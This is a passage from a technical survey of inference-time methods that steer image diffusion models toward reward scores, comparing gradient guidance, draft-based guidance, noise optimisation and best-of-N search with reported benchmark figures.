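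3. Subtract a multiple of this gradient from the predicted noise. This is called forward guidance.
4. Recompute x̂_0 from the adjusted noise. Improve it directly with several small steps up the reward's gradient, without going through the denoising network. Call the total change Δ.
5. Subtract √(a_t / (1 − a_t)) · Δ from the predicted noise, so that image and noise still add up to x_t. Steps 4 and 5 are called backward guidance.
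6. Take an ordinary denoising step to x_{t−1} with the adjusted noise.
7. Add fresh noise to return to level t and start again from step 1. After a fixed number of repeats, move on to the next level.

At a_t = 0.36, for example, brightening a pixel by 0.2 in step 4 lowers its predicted noise by 0.15 in step 5. *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback* (2023) uses the same backward guidance, with the logarithm of a learned reward as the objective.

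Backward guidance leaves out the variance factor, so it can also change features on which all the likely final images agree. This makes it stronger, but also more likely to produce an image the model would never generate on its own. The repeats in step 7 probably reduce this risk, because the network processes the image again and can fit the change into a plausible picture.

### What gradient guidance costs and where it fails

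*Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) measured the time and memory Universal Guidance needs on GenEval prompts, with ImageReward as the reward. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 100 steps, the guidance increased the time for four images from 7 to 58 seconds on an A100 GPU, and the memory from 8.9 to 28.2 GiB. On the larger SDXL, four images no longer fit in memory together, and generating them one at a time took 334 seconds instead of 42.

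These images took longer to generate and also scored worse on every measure except the target. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ImageReward rose from −0.001 to 0.326, but GenEval fell from 0.426 to 0.355, so fewer images contained what the prompt described. The held-out preference score HPS fell from 0.263 to 0.236. Stronger guidance made the images look unnatural. Kim, Shin and colleagues blame the use of r(x̂_0), and show that the error in r(x̂_0) grows in proportion to 1/α.

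DATE, a later gradient method that also adjusts the prompt's embedding during generation, seems to avoid part of the damage. It reached a higher ImageReward score, 0.364, and its GenEval score rose slightly to 0.438. But it still took 33 seconds and almost three times the usual memory.

The best time to apply guidance is hard to find because x̂_0 becomes reliable only as the image's composition becomes fixed. Kim, Kim and colleagues (*Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, 2026) note that developers have to find the most effective window again for each new model. Their method does not use gradients, but it has the same problem because it also relies on x̂_0.

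Gradient guidance also needs a reward with a useful gradient. File size and a person's choice have none. A reward of 1 for a cat on the right and 0 for a cat anywhere else has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so guidance would never move the cat to the right.

### Steering with scores alone

A random sampler adds fresh noise at every step, and some draws lead to better images than others. *Training-free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons* (Yeh, Lee and Chen, 2024) uses this variation to steer sampling without gradients. Its method, Demon, draws several noise arrays, scores the images they lead to, and combines the arrays, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. The combined noise must then be rescaled to the standard deviation the sampler expects, because averaging reduces it. For example, an even average of four independent arrays has half the standard deviation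 of one.

Demon uses only the reward's scores, so the reward can be a black box. Rewards in the experiments included vision-language models behind an API and live human judgements. Yeh and colleagues report much higher average aesthetic scores and believe Demon was the first method to align diffusion models with preferences at inference time without backpropagation. Demon needs a random sampler because a deterministic one adds no noise to reweight.

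Best-of-N Guidance (BoNG), the method of Kim, Kim and colleagues, generates a batch of images together and steers the batch toward its best member. At each guided step, the program computes x̂_0 for every image in the batch, scores them all and finds the best. It then moves each of the other predictions toward it:

x̂_0 ← x̂_0 + w · (x̂_0^best − x̂_0)

At w = 1, every image in the batch has the same predicted clean image for that step. The images still differ, because each x_t keeps its own noise and the guidance acts only within a limited window. The best image continues as usual. BoNG needs no extra runs of the denoising network, because ordinary sampling already computes x̂_0.

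The method improves the average image in a batch more reliably than the best one. With HPS v2 as the reward on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average HPS v2 score of four images rose from 0.263 to 0.276, and their average GenEval score rose from 0.427 to 0.487. The best image's HPS v2 score rose only from 0.287 to 0.288, and its GenEval score fell from 0.517 to 0.514. With ImageReward as the reward, the best image improved on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On SDXL with 50 deterministic steps, however, plain best-of-N had a slightly higher GenEval score at every batch size from two to four.

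### Looking ahead with rough drafts

Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance, or LiDAR, is how Kim, Shin and colleagues avoid both the gradient and the blurred x̂_0. Before generating the real image, LiDAR makes a set of rough drafts from the same prompt, typically 50 images with only five denoising steps each, and scores them. During the real generation, the program asks how well each draft x^i would explain the current noisy image. The weight of a draft is

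w_i ∝ exp(−‖x_t − √a_t · x^i‖² / (2(1 − a_t)))

with all the weights adding up to one. A second set of weights, w_i^r, multiplies each w_i by exp(r_i/α) and rescales them to add up to one again. At standard strength, LiDAR then shifts x̂_0 by

Σ (w_i^r − w_i) · x^i

which is the reward-weighted average of the drafts minus their plain average. If two drafts explain x_t equally well and have rewards of 0 and 2, their weights at α = 1 change from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.12 and 0.88. The shift is 0.38 times the difference between the drafts, toward the better one.

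The formula contains no neural network, so it takes almost no time to evaluate. The same drafts can be reused for every step and for every image from that prompt. Even three drafts of three steps each raised ImageReward from −0.001 to 0.109 and GenEval from 0.426 to 0.439, while the time to generate four images rose from 7.1 to 7.4 seconds.

Kim, Kim and colleagues compared LiDAR and BoNG with the gradient methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The scores are averages over four images per prompt, and the times are for all four:

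| Method | ImageReward (target) | CLIP similarity | GenEval | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.001 | 0.271 | 0.426 | 7.1 s | 8.9 GiB |
| Best four of five images | 0.180 | 0.275 | 0.453 | 8.8 s | 10.0 GiB |
| Universal Guidance | 0.326 | 0.262 | 0.355 | 58.4 s | 28.2 GiB |
| DATE | 0.364 | 0.274 | 0.438 | 32.9 s | 24.7 GiB |
| LiDAR, 50 drafts | 0.384 | 0.278 | 0.478 | 13.4 s | 8.9 GiB |
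| BoNG | 0.506 | 0.280 | 0.511 | 8.1 s | 8.9 GiB |

Generating a fifth image and discarding the worst raised the GenEval score more than either gradient method, and took about a quarter of DATE's time. The two methods without gradients also improved the held-out scores, perhaps because they steer toward images the model itself produced or predicted. LiDAR and BoNG share several developers, so the comparison is not independent. The gap between LiDAR and BoNG shrinks when the goal is a single best image and each runs for about eight seconds. BoNG then has an ImageReward score of 0.894 and LiDAR 0.866.

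In the main SDXL test by Kim, Shin and colleagues, LiDAR scored higher than DATE on GenEval and was about three times faster. It took 79 to 98 seconds, depending on how it made the drafts, while DATE took 272. They also report that LiDAR matched DATE's best GenEval result on SDXL 9.5 times faster. That figure cannot describe total time in the main test, because it would put LiDAR at about 29 seconds, and even unguided sampling took 42.

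### Steepest Guidance

Even when a sampler scores real endings instead of x̂_0, the logarithm in the soft value biases estimates based on only a few of them. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Steepest Guidance*, avoid the logarithm by following the ordinary average reward of the possible endings. Their push is proportional to

average over k endings of r(x_0^i) · (x_0^i − x̂_0)

The formula pushes the image toward endings with high rewards. If two endings have rewards of 0 and 2 and x̂_0 lies halfway between them, the push points directly toward the better one. The formula uses only the reward values, so it works with black-box rewards. With true random endings, it is correct on average for any k. Running all the remaining steps several times takes too long, so Takakura and colleagues use fast approximations of the endings. The guarantee then holds only approximately.

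The tests of Steepest Guidance used four or eight endings per step and the prompt "A portrait photo of a golden-yellow lion". On FLUX.1, the method raised the average ImageReward score of 32 images from 0.05 to 1.66. SVDD, which tries several continuations at each step and favours the promising ones, reached 0.92. DOIT, which also weights endings by their rewards but estimates the soft value, reached 0.45. With small file size as the reward on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Steepest Guidance improved the score from −14.35 to −5.25, while SVDD improved it only to −13.54. These gains are large, but each was measured on the reward used for guidance, so they do not show whether the images looked better.

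The same approach can optimise properties of a whole batch, such as its variety or the average reward of its worst half. In a test, maximising the worst half's average gave that half a higher score than maximising the average of the whole batch. This could help a service that shows people several images, since one bad image can spoil a set.

### Shortening the path of the gradient

RadAG pushes the image away from a prediction made with damaged attention. It needs the reward's gradient only with respect to the attention weights in one late layer, so on the smaller FLUX.2-klein model it backpropagates through only the last 4 of 25 blocks and reruns only those 4 to get the damaged prediction.

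Jeon and Kim chose attention because it strongly affects the reward in the parts of the image that contain objects. Of the positions whose attention affected PickScore most, 55% fell on the object, which covered 15% of the image on average. PAG and SEG, which degrade attention without using a reward, did not concentrate their changes on the object.

The saving depends on how much of the time goes to the backward pass. With PickScore as the reward and four denoising steps, these were the times per image on an RTX A6000 GPU:

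| Method | FLUX.2-klein, smaller model | FLUX.2-klein, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| DPS | 2.75 s | 4.66 s |
| NoiseTilt | 3.29 s | 5.33 s |
| SVDD, five candidates per step | 4.93 s | 7.82 s |
| RadAG | 1.91 s | 2.80 s |

On the smaller model, RadAG reduced the time for the backward pass through the network from 1.13 to 0.19 seconds. It still needed nearly half a second to take the gradient through the decoder and reward model, and it used slightly more memory than DPS. Jeon and Kim report that RadAG takes 30–65% less time than the gradient and candidate methods.

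That range does not hold for every model. On Stable Diffusion 3, RadAG took 7.5 seconds against 10.3 for DPS and had a much higher PickScore, 25.27 against 23.31. FreeDoM, which repeats some guided steps, scored higher still at 25.59 but took 17.1 seconds. On SDXL, RadAG saved almost no time, at 39.4 seconds against 40.0 for DPS, and its PickScore was lower, at 24.56 against 24.69. The layer that worked best for RadAG is at the bottom of SDXL's U-shaped network, so the gradient still has to travel through the whole second half of the network.

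Other methods skip the network's derivative altogether. FlowChef, for example, treats a change in x̂_0 as if it were a change in x_t. This saves more time but loses the variance factor that keeps guidance from altering settled features.

By contrast, *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds this derivative to classifier-free guidance, which normally lacks it. Its sampling method, VOG, uses log p(x_0 | c) − log p(x_0) as the reward, the log of the ratio behind classifier-free guidance. Classifier-free guidance adds the difference between the two noise predictions directly, while VOG first passes it back through the derivative of x̂_0. Wang and colleagues prove that if all real images lay on a flat surface and the network were perfect, the correction would never point off that surface. Real images do not lie on a flat surface, and VOG approximates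 the derivative and recomputes it only at some steps, so the proof motivates the method but does not guarantee its results.

On ImageNet, VOG improved DiT-XL/2's FID from 2.27 to 2.04 with 250 steps and from 7.58 to 4.44 with 25 steps. VOG uses no external reward, so it counts as implicit guidance. DVOC, a method in the same framework, uses an external reward but fine-tunes the model.

### Steering by several rewards at once

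The simplest way to combine rewards is a weighted sum. A gradient method then follows the weighted sum of the gradients, and the tilt becomes the product of the separate tilts. The weights are meaningful only if the rewards have comparable scales, since otherwise the one that varies most dominates. Kim, Kim and colleagues therefore subtract each reward's mean and divide by its standard deviation before combining them.

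LiDAR makes it easy to try different mixtures of rewards because the drafts and their scores don't depend on the weights. Scoring 50 drafts with two rewards takes 100 reward evaluations. Those scores can be reused for any number of mixtures, though each new mixture still requires generating a new final image.

Kim, Shin and colleagues mixed ImageReward and CLIP similarity on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

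| Weights (ImageReward : CLIP) | CLIP similarity | ImageReward | GenEval (held out) | HPS (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.271 | −0.001 | 0.426 | 0.263 |
| 0 : 100 | 0.280 | 0.213 | 0.454 | 0.264 |
| 40 : 60 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.476 | 0.268 |
| 100 : 0 | 0.278 | 0.384 | 0.478 | 0.276 |

The 40:60 mixture scored close to the best on both target rewards, but ImageReward alone did better on the held-out scores. The two target rewards are also correlated on the drafts, which made them easier to optimize together. Conflicting rewards, such as small file size and fine detail, would force a trade-off.

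### Which methods sample from the tilted distribution

Most of these methods take the reward-tilted distribution as their starting point, but few sample from it. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, worked out what gradient guidance produces in cases simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose a model's outputs are single numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward is −(x − 3)², which is highest at 3, and α = 1. The tilted distribution has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.33. Guidance that estimates the soft value from one random ending gives a mean of 3.23 and a variance of 0.14, so the mean is past the reward's maximum and the outputs vary too little. In this example, scoring x̂_0 gives the same push on average.

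Even a smooth, simple reward can therefore lead to over-optimisation. The benefit of averaging over more endings grows very slowly, because the result with k endings differs from the result with one ending by at most an amount proportional to √(log k).

Dandapanthula and Boffi correct the overshoot by raising the temperature while the image is still undecided:

α_t = α + 2 · Var(x_0 | x_t)

In the example, α_t starts at 3 and falls to 1, so guidance begins at a third of its normal strength. This damping gives exactly the right distribution for bell curves that are equally wide in every direction. The variance of real images is unknown, so the user has to tune this value by hand. On FLUX.1, with a reward for blueness, ordinary guidance removed the orange from a fox's fur. The damped version kept the fur orange and turned the sweater and background blue. The evidence on images consists of individual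 pictures like this one, so it is hard to say how often damping helps.

Even with damping, gradient guidance cannot shift outputs from one distinct kind of image to another. Suppose half of a model's outputs have a reward of 0 and the other half a reward of 2. In the tilted distribution at α = 1, 88% of images have a reward of 2. Gradient guidance leaves the share at 50%, however many endings it uses, because the reward's gradient is zero at every image the model generates. Favoring the better group requires comparing the rewards of several images.

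LiDAR has better theoretical support for sampling from the tilted distribution, since Kim, Shin and colleagues prove that its errors shrink with more drafts and more accurate ones. But they set 1/α to 5,000 in their experiments, so a lead of 0.001 in reward multiplies an image's odds by almost 150, and the target is practically the highest-scoring images alone. Kim, Kim and colleagues show that BoNG corresponds to the limit where α reaches zero. The proof for RadAG covers only a small increase in the reward of x̂_0 and involves no target distribution. These methods raise the score, and they keep the images reasonable by limiting their strength, acting only within a limited window or using the model's own drafts.

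Steepest Guidance also has a different target, because it follows the average reward. In the earlier example, continuation A ends with a reward of 0 or 2 and continuation B always ends with 1. The tilted distribution gives more weight to A, but Steepest Guidance treats them equally. Takakura and colleagues therefore propose a regularised version, which adds extra noise and a pull toward the original model. They tested both versions on a model whose outputs form two bumps, with a reward for the right-hand one. The basic version moved the outputs to the correct bump but distorted its shape, while the regularised version came close to the tilted distribution. Nobody can compute that distribution for images, so they could only use ImageReward scores as a proxy. At a given level of blueness, the regularised version kept these scores higher.

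## Optimising the starting noise against a reward

Noise optimisation generates a finished image, scores it with the reward model, and then adjusts the starting noise to improve the score. The reward model therefore always scores a sharp image, whereas gradient guidance relies on scores of the blurred estimate x̂_0, which are often misleading. However, each adjustment requires generating the image again.

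### The loop

With the weights, prompt and sampler fixed, the finished image depends only on the random numbers that went in. Write this as x_0 = M(z), where z is the noise and M is the whole sampling process. The reward r(M(z)) is then a function of the noise, and gradient ascent can raise it:

1. Generate the image x_0 = M(z).
2. Decode it and score it with the reward model.
3. Backpropagate the score through the reward model, the decoder and every denoising step, to get its gradient with respect to z.
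4. Update the noise, z ← z + η · ∇_z r(M(z)), where η is the step size, and return to step 1.

InitNO also improves the starting noise by gradient descent, but its loss comes from the attention maps of a single denoising step.

The gradient only describes how the reward responds to small changes in the noise. For a pixel that is black or white equally often, a perfect deterministic sampler turns negative starting noise into black and positive noise into white. If the noise is −1.5, a slightly different value still gives black, so the gradient of brightness is zero and optimisation never changes the noise. Real images vary more smoothly, but optimised images tend to keep many details of the image they started from.

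### The cost of optimising noise

Updating the starting noise 50 times with a 100-step sampler takes 5,000 denoising steps for one image. Classifier-free guidance doubles that to 10,000 network evaluations. These counts exclude the backward passes, which usually take longer than the forward ones. Best-of-N could use the same 5,000 steps to generate 50 separate images without backward passes, so the optimised image should be better than the best of those 50 to justify the compute.

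Early methods for optimising the starting noise were slow. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) reports that DOODL, a 2023 method that optimises noise through a 50-step version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, takes 20 minutes per image, and that D-Flow, a related method, takes 40 minutes.

### Direct Noise Optimization

Most earlier methods used a deterministic sampler and changed only the starting noise x_T. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduces Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), which uses a random sampler and also changes the fresh noise z_t added at each step. With 50 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5, this increases the number of adjustable values from 16,384 to more than 800,000.

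A random sampler can reproduce any image that the deterministic one makes, given the right fresh noise, so its best reachable reward is at least as high. In experiments its reward also rose faster, which does not follow from this argument.

Like DRaFT, DNO uses gradient checkpointing, which recomputes most intermediate results during the backward pass instead of storing them. This requires extra forward computation but reduces the memory needed to 15–20 GB.

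Each score in the table below comes from a separate run that optimised that score. The times are for one image on an A800 GPU.

| Method | Time per image | Aesthetic score | HPS v2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2 s | 5.37 | 0.278 | 21.11 |
| DNO | 1 min | 5.75 | 0.285 | 21.25 |
| DNO | 3 min | 7.20 | 0.303 | 23.17 |
| DNO | 5 min | 8.59 | 0.324 | 25.13 |
| Best-of-N | 10 min | 6.53 | 0.298 | 22.09 |

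Fine-tuning with AlignProp reached an aesthetic score of 8.94 after about 12 hours of training. DNO takes five minutes per image, so generating 144 images also takes 12 hours. DNO therefore makes more sense than fine-tuning when only a few images are needed or the reward changes often.

Using fewer denoising steps helps a lot because it leaves time for more updates. With 15 steps, DNO reached an HPS v2 score of 0.341 in one minute, higher than it reached in five minutes with 50 steps.

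DNO was optimising all of these scores. Zhang and colleagues later used HPS v2 to steer Stable Diffusion 1.5 and checked the results with a different score, ImageReward. On one set of 400 prompts, DNO reached 0.591 and best-of-10 reached 0.565. On a second set of 1,600 prompts, DNO did worse, at 0.414 against 0.610. DNO also took 427 seconds per image on an H100 GPU, compared with 6.3 seconds for best-of-10, so the case for DNO on general image quality is weak.

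### Testing whether the noise still looks Gaussian

The noise used to train a diffusion model is Gaussian, and optimisation can push the starting noise z far from anything in that training. When Tang and colleagues optimised z for brightness with the prompt "black duck", the duck was white after 50 updates.

Checking the probability density or overall size of the noise is not enough to tell whether it resembles a typical Gaussian sample. An array of zeros has the highest density, yet a Gaussian practically never produces one, and Stable Diffusion turns it into an image with nothing recognisable in it. Tang and colleagues repeated one quarter of an array four times, which keeps its overall size normal, and also got a poor image.

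Their test looks at the average and the correlations instead. It splits the noise into m groups of k numbers, with k = 2 by default, and computes two quantities. M_1 is the length of the average group, which should be near zero. M_2 measures how far the groups' covariance matrix is from the identity matrix, which is what independent numbers with variance 1 would give. Known inequalities then limit how likely such values are for real Gaussian noise. For the average, the limit is

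p_1 = min(2 · exp(−m · M_1² / (2k)), 1)

For one array of 16,384 numbers, m is 8,192. An M_1 of 0.05 gives a p_1 of about 1%, and an M_1 of 0.1 gives less than three in a billion. A similar formula gives p_2 from M_2.

Gaussian noise remains Gaussian when its entries are shuffled, so the test repeats both calculations on 100 random shufflings and uses the lowest probability as the warning signal. During optimisation, DNO adds a smoother version of this signal to the reward. The added term is γ times the average of log p_1 + log p_2 over random shufflings, where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

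The penalty slightly slowed optimisation in the brightness experiment but kept the images closer to their prompts. At almost the same brightness, a "black rabbit" was more likely to stay black, with the background becoming brighter instead. When Tang and colleagues optimised the aesthetic score, the penalty also kept HPS v2 and PickScore from falling. However, noise with a low penalty can still produce a bad image, and a later method, MIRA, constrains the image instead.

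### Rewards without a gradient

When the reward is a black box, DNO estimates only the reward's part of the gradient. It computes the gradient through the sampler exactly, because the sampler is differentiable.

The obvious estimate adds random noise to the finished image and measures how the score changes. This worked poorly for the aesthetic score, probably because the scorer does not handle speckled images well. A better version, Hybrid-2, makes small changes to z, generates a few neighbouring images x_i, and averages

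(r(x_i) − r(x_0)) · (x_i − x_0)

The result points toward higher-scoring neighbours, much like the direction used in Steepest Guidance. The diffusion model generates every image that the reward scores.

Hybrid-2 improved both file size and the aesthetic score faster than the other two estimators tested. But it generates four extra images per update, so a 50-step sampler runs 250 denoising steps before each backward pass. It also took many more updates than DNO with the true gradient. Other methods search over the noise without gradients.

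### ReNO and one-step generators

Eyring and colleagues reduced the computation by using one-step generators such as SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo. Distillation trains these networks to do in one step what a slower diffusion model does in many, so 50 updates take 50 denoising steps instead of 5,000. The gradient also passes through the network only once per update, avoiding the long chain of steps in which gradients can explode or vanish.

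ReNO (reward-based noise optimisation) runs this loop for 50 updates, limits the size of each gradient, and returns the highest-scoring image it made along the way. Its reward is a weighted sum:

1 · ImageReward + 5 · HPS v2.1 + 0.05 · PickScore + 1 · CLIP

ReNO's weights mainly compensate for the rewards' different scales, since PickScore is usually between 20 and 30 and HPS v2 between 0.2 and 0.4. They still leave ImageReward with the most influence. A small penalty keeps the noise at a typical length, about 128 for an array of 16,384 numbers. This is a weaker check than DNO's, because noise made of four identical quarters would pass it. ReNO also relies on stopping the optimisation early.

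One reason to combine several rewards is to limit reward hacking. On SD-Turbo, optimising for CLIP alone raised a score for correct colours from 0.55 to 0.66 but lowered the aesthetic score from 5.65 to 5.48. Using all four rewards together raised the colour score to 0.78 and the aesthetic score to 5.70. Most of the colour gain came from ImageReward, which reached 0.77 on its own.

GenEval is a fairly independent test because it uses an object detector that ReNO does not optimise:

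| Generator | GenEval | GenEval with ReNO | Position only | Position with ReNO | Time with ReNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 20 s |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 30 s |
| HyperSDXL | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 50 s |
| FLUX-schnell | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 30 s |

The 8-billion-parameter version of Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.68 overall and 0.40 on position. ReNO brings one-step models close to that overall score, and FLUX-schnell above it, but does little for relations such as "left of". This fits Su and colleagues' finding that ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 can barely distinguish left from right.

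Eyring and colleagues also left each reward out of the sum in turn and checked whether optimising the others improved its score. The score improved for 74% to 98% of images, depending on the generator and the reward.

Crowd workers also preferred the results. On about 1,000 prompts, they chose SD-Turbo with ReNO over plain SD-Turbo 77% of the time, and over 50-step SDXL more than 60% of the time. HyperSDXL with ReNO narrowly beat Stable Diffusion 3, winning 54% of comparisons. Eyring and colleagues warn that such studies can be noisy.

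It is less clear how much of ReNO's gain requires gradients. Using a reward to select among several SD-Turbo images, without gradients, raised the colour score from 0.55 to 0.72, an increase about three-quarters as large as ReNO's. ReNO also needs a lot of memory, from 15 GB for SD-Turbo to 50 GB for FLUX-schnell.

ReNO made SD-Turbo's images more varied, which is unusual for a reward-guided method. Across 50 seeds per prompt, the average similarity between images fell from 0.77 to 0.71. The multi-step model that SD-Turbo came from was still more varied, with an average similarity of 0.62.

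### Optimising the negative prompt or the prompt

A reward's gradient can also optimise inputs other than the starting noise. *ReNeg* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) optimises the negative prompt's embedding. It starts from the empty prompt's embedding and trains it for 4,000 updates on 10,000 prompts, with HPS v2.1 as the reward. During training, each denoising run stops at a random point in the last 10 of its 30 steps and scores x̂_0, which is fairly sharp by then. The gradient goes back through only that step.

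On the 1,632 prompts of Parti-Prompts, the learned embedding raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's HPS v2.1 score (multiplied by 100) from 25.7 to 29.2, compared with 26.8 for a carefully written negative prompt. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the images sometimes stray from the prompt, which matches the drop in CLIPScore that Zhang and colleagues found.

DATE changes the embedding c of the user's own prompt while the image forms. At selected denoising steps it computes x̂_0, scores it, and sets

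c_t = c + ρ · ∇_c r(x̂_0) / ‖∇_c r(x̂_0)‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of the gradient. Every update therefore moves the embedding by the same distance ρ, normally 0.5. Na, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adaptive Text Embedding for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give an example in which the original embedding led to two men and the updates corrected the picture to the one man in the prompt.

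DATE makes the image only once, so it takes much less time than DNO. When DATE optimised ImageReward on Stable Diffusion 1.5, updating at 10% of the steps raised the score from 0.21 to 0.48 and the time for 64 images from 5.6 to 7.8 minutes. Updating at every step raised the score to 1.30 but took 24.2 minutes. FID stayed near 18 throughout, so the images as a set matched real ones about as well as before. Updates in the middle and late steps, when x̂_0 is sharper, worked best.

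### Direct Trajectory Optimization

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Direct Trajectory Optimization (DTO), avoids backpropagating through the denoising network at all. DTO generates an image normally, then treats the network's noise predictions ε_T, …, ε_1 as free numbers that it can adjust along with x_T. For a typical deterministic sampler, the finished image is just a weighted sum of them:

x_0 = A · x_T + Σ_t B_t · ε_t

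The sampler fixes the constants A and B_t, so the gradient for each prediction is the reward's gradient at the finished image multiplied by B_t. Only the decoder and the reward model need a backward pass.

However, because these gradients all point the same way, the update by itself has the same effect as moving the finished latent image directly up the reward's gradient, which is close to an adversarial attack on the reward model.

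DTO counters this by sampling again after each update. In the first half of generation, it mixes each adjusted prediction with a new one from the network:

ε̂_t = ε_t′ + w_t · (ε_t − ε_t′)

Here ε_t′ is the network's new prediction, and w_t = 1 − t/T. The weight on the adjusted prediction rises from zero at the start to one half at the midpoint, then is 1 throughout the second half.

DTO needs this correction to avoid producing noisy images. Without it, the HPS v2 score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 40.8 to 44.5, but ImageReward fell from 0.70 to −0.04 and FID rose from 131 to 236.

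With 10 updates, DTO took 16.7 seconds per image, about the same as DATE. Zhang and colleagues describe DTO as 10 times faster than DNO, but their own timings make it about 26 times faster. They tested it on five models, with HPS v2 as the reward and ImageReward held out:

| Model | HPS v2: unguided | HPS v2: best-of-10 | HPS v2: DTO | ImageReward: unguided | ImageReward: best-of-10 | ImageReward: DTO |
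|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 23.5 | 27.5 | 40.8 | 0.015 | 0.565 | 0.702 |
| SDXL | 28.2 | 30.9 | 43.0 | 0.874 | 1.155 | 1.220 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 29.7 | 32.1 | 43.8 | 1.105 | 1.269 | 1.289 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 30.2 | 32.3 | 45.9 | 1.097 | 1.293 | 1.372 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 31.0 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 1.145 | 1.252 | 1.279 |

DTO raised the target score by 10 to 17 points, compared with 2 to 4 for best-of-10. On ImageReward, DTO's lead over best-of-10 was much smaller, and with Stable Diffusion 3 it was not statistically significant. All five of DTO's HPS v2 averages are above 40, the top of the range that Eyring and colleagues give for most images. Much of the gain is therefore probably specific to the target scorer.

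Two annotators rated 50 images per method from 1 to 5. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DTO averaged 3.60, while best-of-10, DNO, ReNeg and DATE all averaged between 3.31 and 3.36. On Stable Diffusion 3, DTO averaged 4.26 and best-of-10 averaged 4.14. The study is small, but it suggests that people can see some of the improvement.

The starting noise still matters here. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing only x_T raised the HPS v2 score to 37.5, about four-fifths of the full gain. Changing only the predictions in the second half of generation barely helped, giving a score of 24.3.

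### What carries over to the next image

Of these methods, only ReNeg reuses what it learns across images. DNO, ReNO and DTO start again for every image, and DATE keeps an updated embedding only until the next update to the same image. Na and colleagues found that DATE's updates for different images of the same prompt pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity below 0.05. DATE therefore seems to correct faults in individual images, whereas ReNeg finds a general change in appearance that the reward favours.

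ReNeg's embedding can also be used in other models that have the same text encoder. When Li and colleagues added it to ControlNet, which generates images from inputs such as a pose, HPS v2.1 rose from 26.8 to 30.8. An optional refinement, which makes ReNeg a form of explicit guidance, updates the embedding up to 10 more times for a particular prompt. This raised the Parti-Prompts score from 29.2 to 29.8.

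ReNeg's initial training saves computation only if the result is reused for enough pictures. The training generated about 256,000 nearly finished images, 64 in each of 4,000 updates. Noise optimisation with 50 updates per picture would generate about as many for 5,000 pictures.

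## Generating several candidates and keeping the best

Best-of-N makes N separate images and keeps the one with the highest reward, whereas noise optimisation improves one image over many rounds. Best-of-N works with any generator and any black-box reward.

Best-of-N can also achieve nearly as high an average reward as a reward-tilted distribution with the same KL divergence from the original model. The earlier example model makes plain, good and striking pictures with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-4 raises the average reward from 0.35 to 0.95, with a KL divergence of 0.46. A reward-tilted distribution with the same divergence would average 0.99.

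Keeping the best of several candidates works poorly when the desired images are rare. If 5% of a model's images are striking, four samples include at least one striking image only 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19% of the time. An even chance requires 14 samples, and a 95% chance requires 59. The gains from extra samples also shrink quickly. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 4 images is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.77, and the best of 100 is 2.51.

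### Searching for better noise

Ma and colleagues compared best-of-N, which they call random search, with two methods that use earlier results to guide the search. One of these, zero-order search, starts from one random noise array, generates images from several arrays close to it, and moves to the array whose image scores highest. Repeating this approximates gradient ascent without computing a gradient. On ImageNet, following the true gradient took more computation and had no significant advantage.

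Their other method, search over paths, changes the noise partway through generation:

1. Denoise N starting arrays to an intermediate noise level.
2. Make M copies of each and add different fresh noise to every copy, which takes them back to a slightly higher noise level.
3. Denoise the copies to below the level they had before step 2, score their predicted clean images x̂_0, and keep the best N.
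4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the images are clean, then keep the best one.

Adding noise back lets a deterministic sampler try several continuations of the same half-finished image.

Neither method beat random search on text prompts. Ma and colleagues tested all three with FLUX.1-dev on the 200 DrawBench prompts. Each search used 2,880 network evaluations, enough for 96 images at 30 steps each. Besides the usual scores, they had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model, rate the chosen images from 0 to 100 on five criteria, including accuracy and visual quality.

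| Score that directed the search | Search method | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One image | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | Random | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | Random | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | Random | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| All three | Random | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |
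| All three | Zero-order | 5.99 | 0.77 | 1.38 | 87.25 |
| All three | Over paths | 6.02 | 0.76 | 1.34 | 86.84 |

Random search also had the highest Gemini rating, whichever single score was used. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of the other two methods, which use their compute budget to refine a few starting points that may be poor. On ImageNet, that narrow range helped because it preserved more variety across the set of images.

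The choice of score mattered more than the choice of search method. Searching for a high aesthetic score lowered CLIPScore, and vice versa. Ma and colleagues call this effect verifier hacking. The combined search ranks the images on each score and averages the ranks so that no single score dominates.

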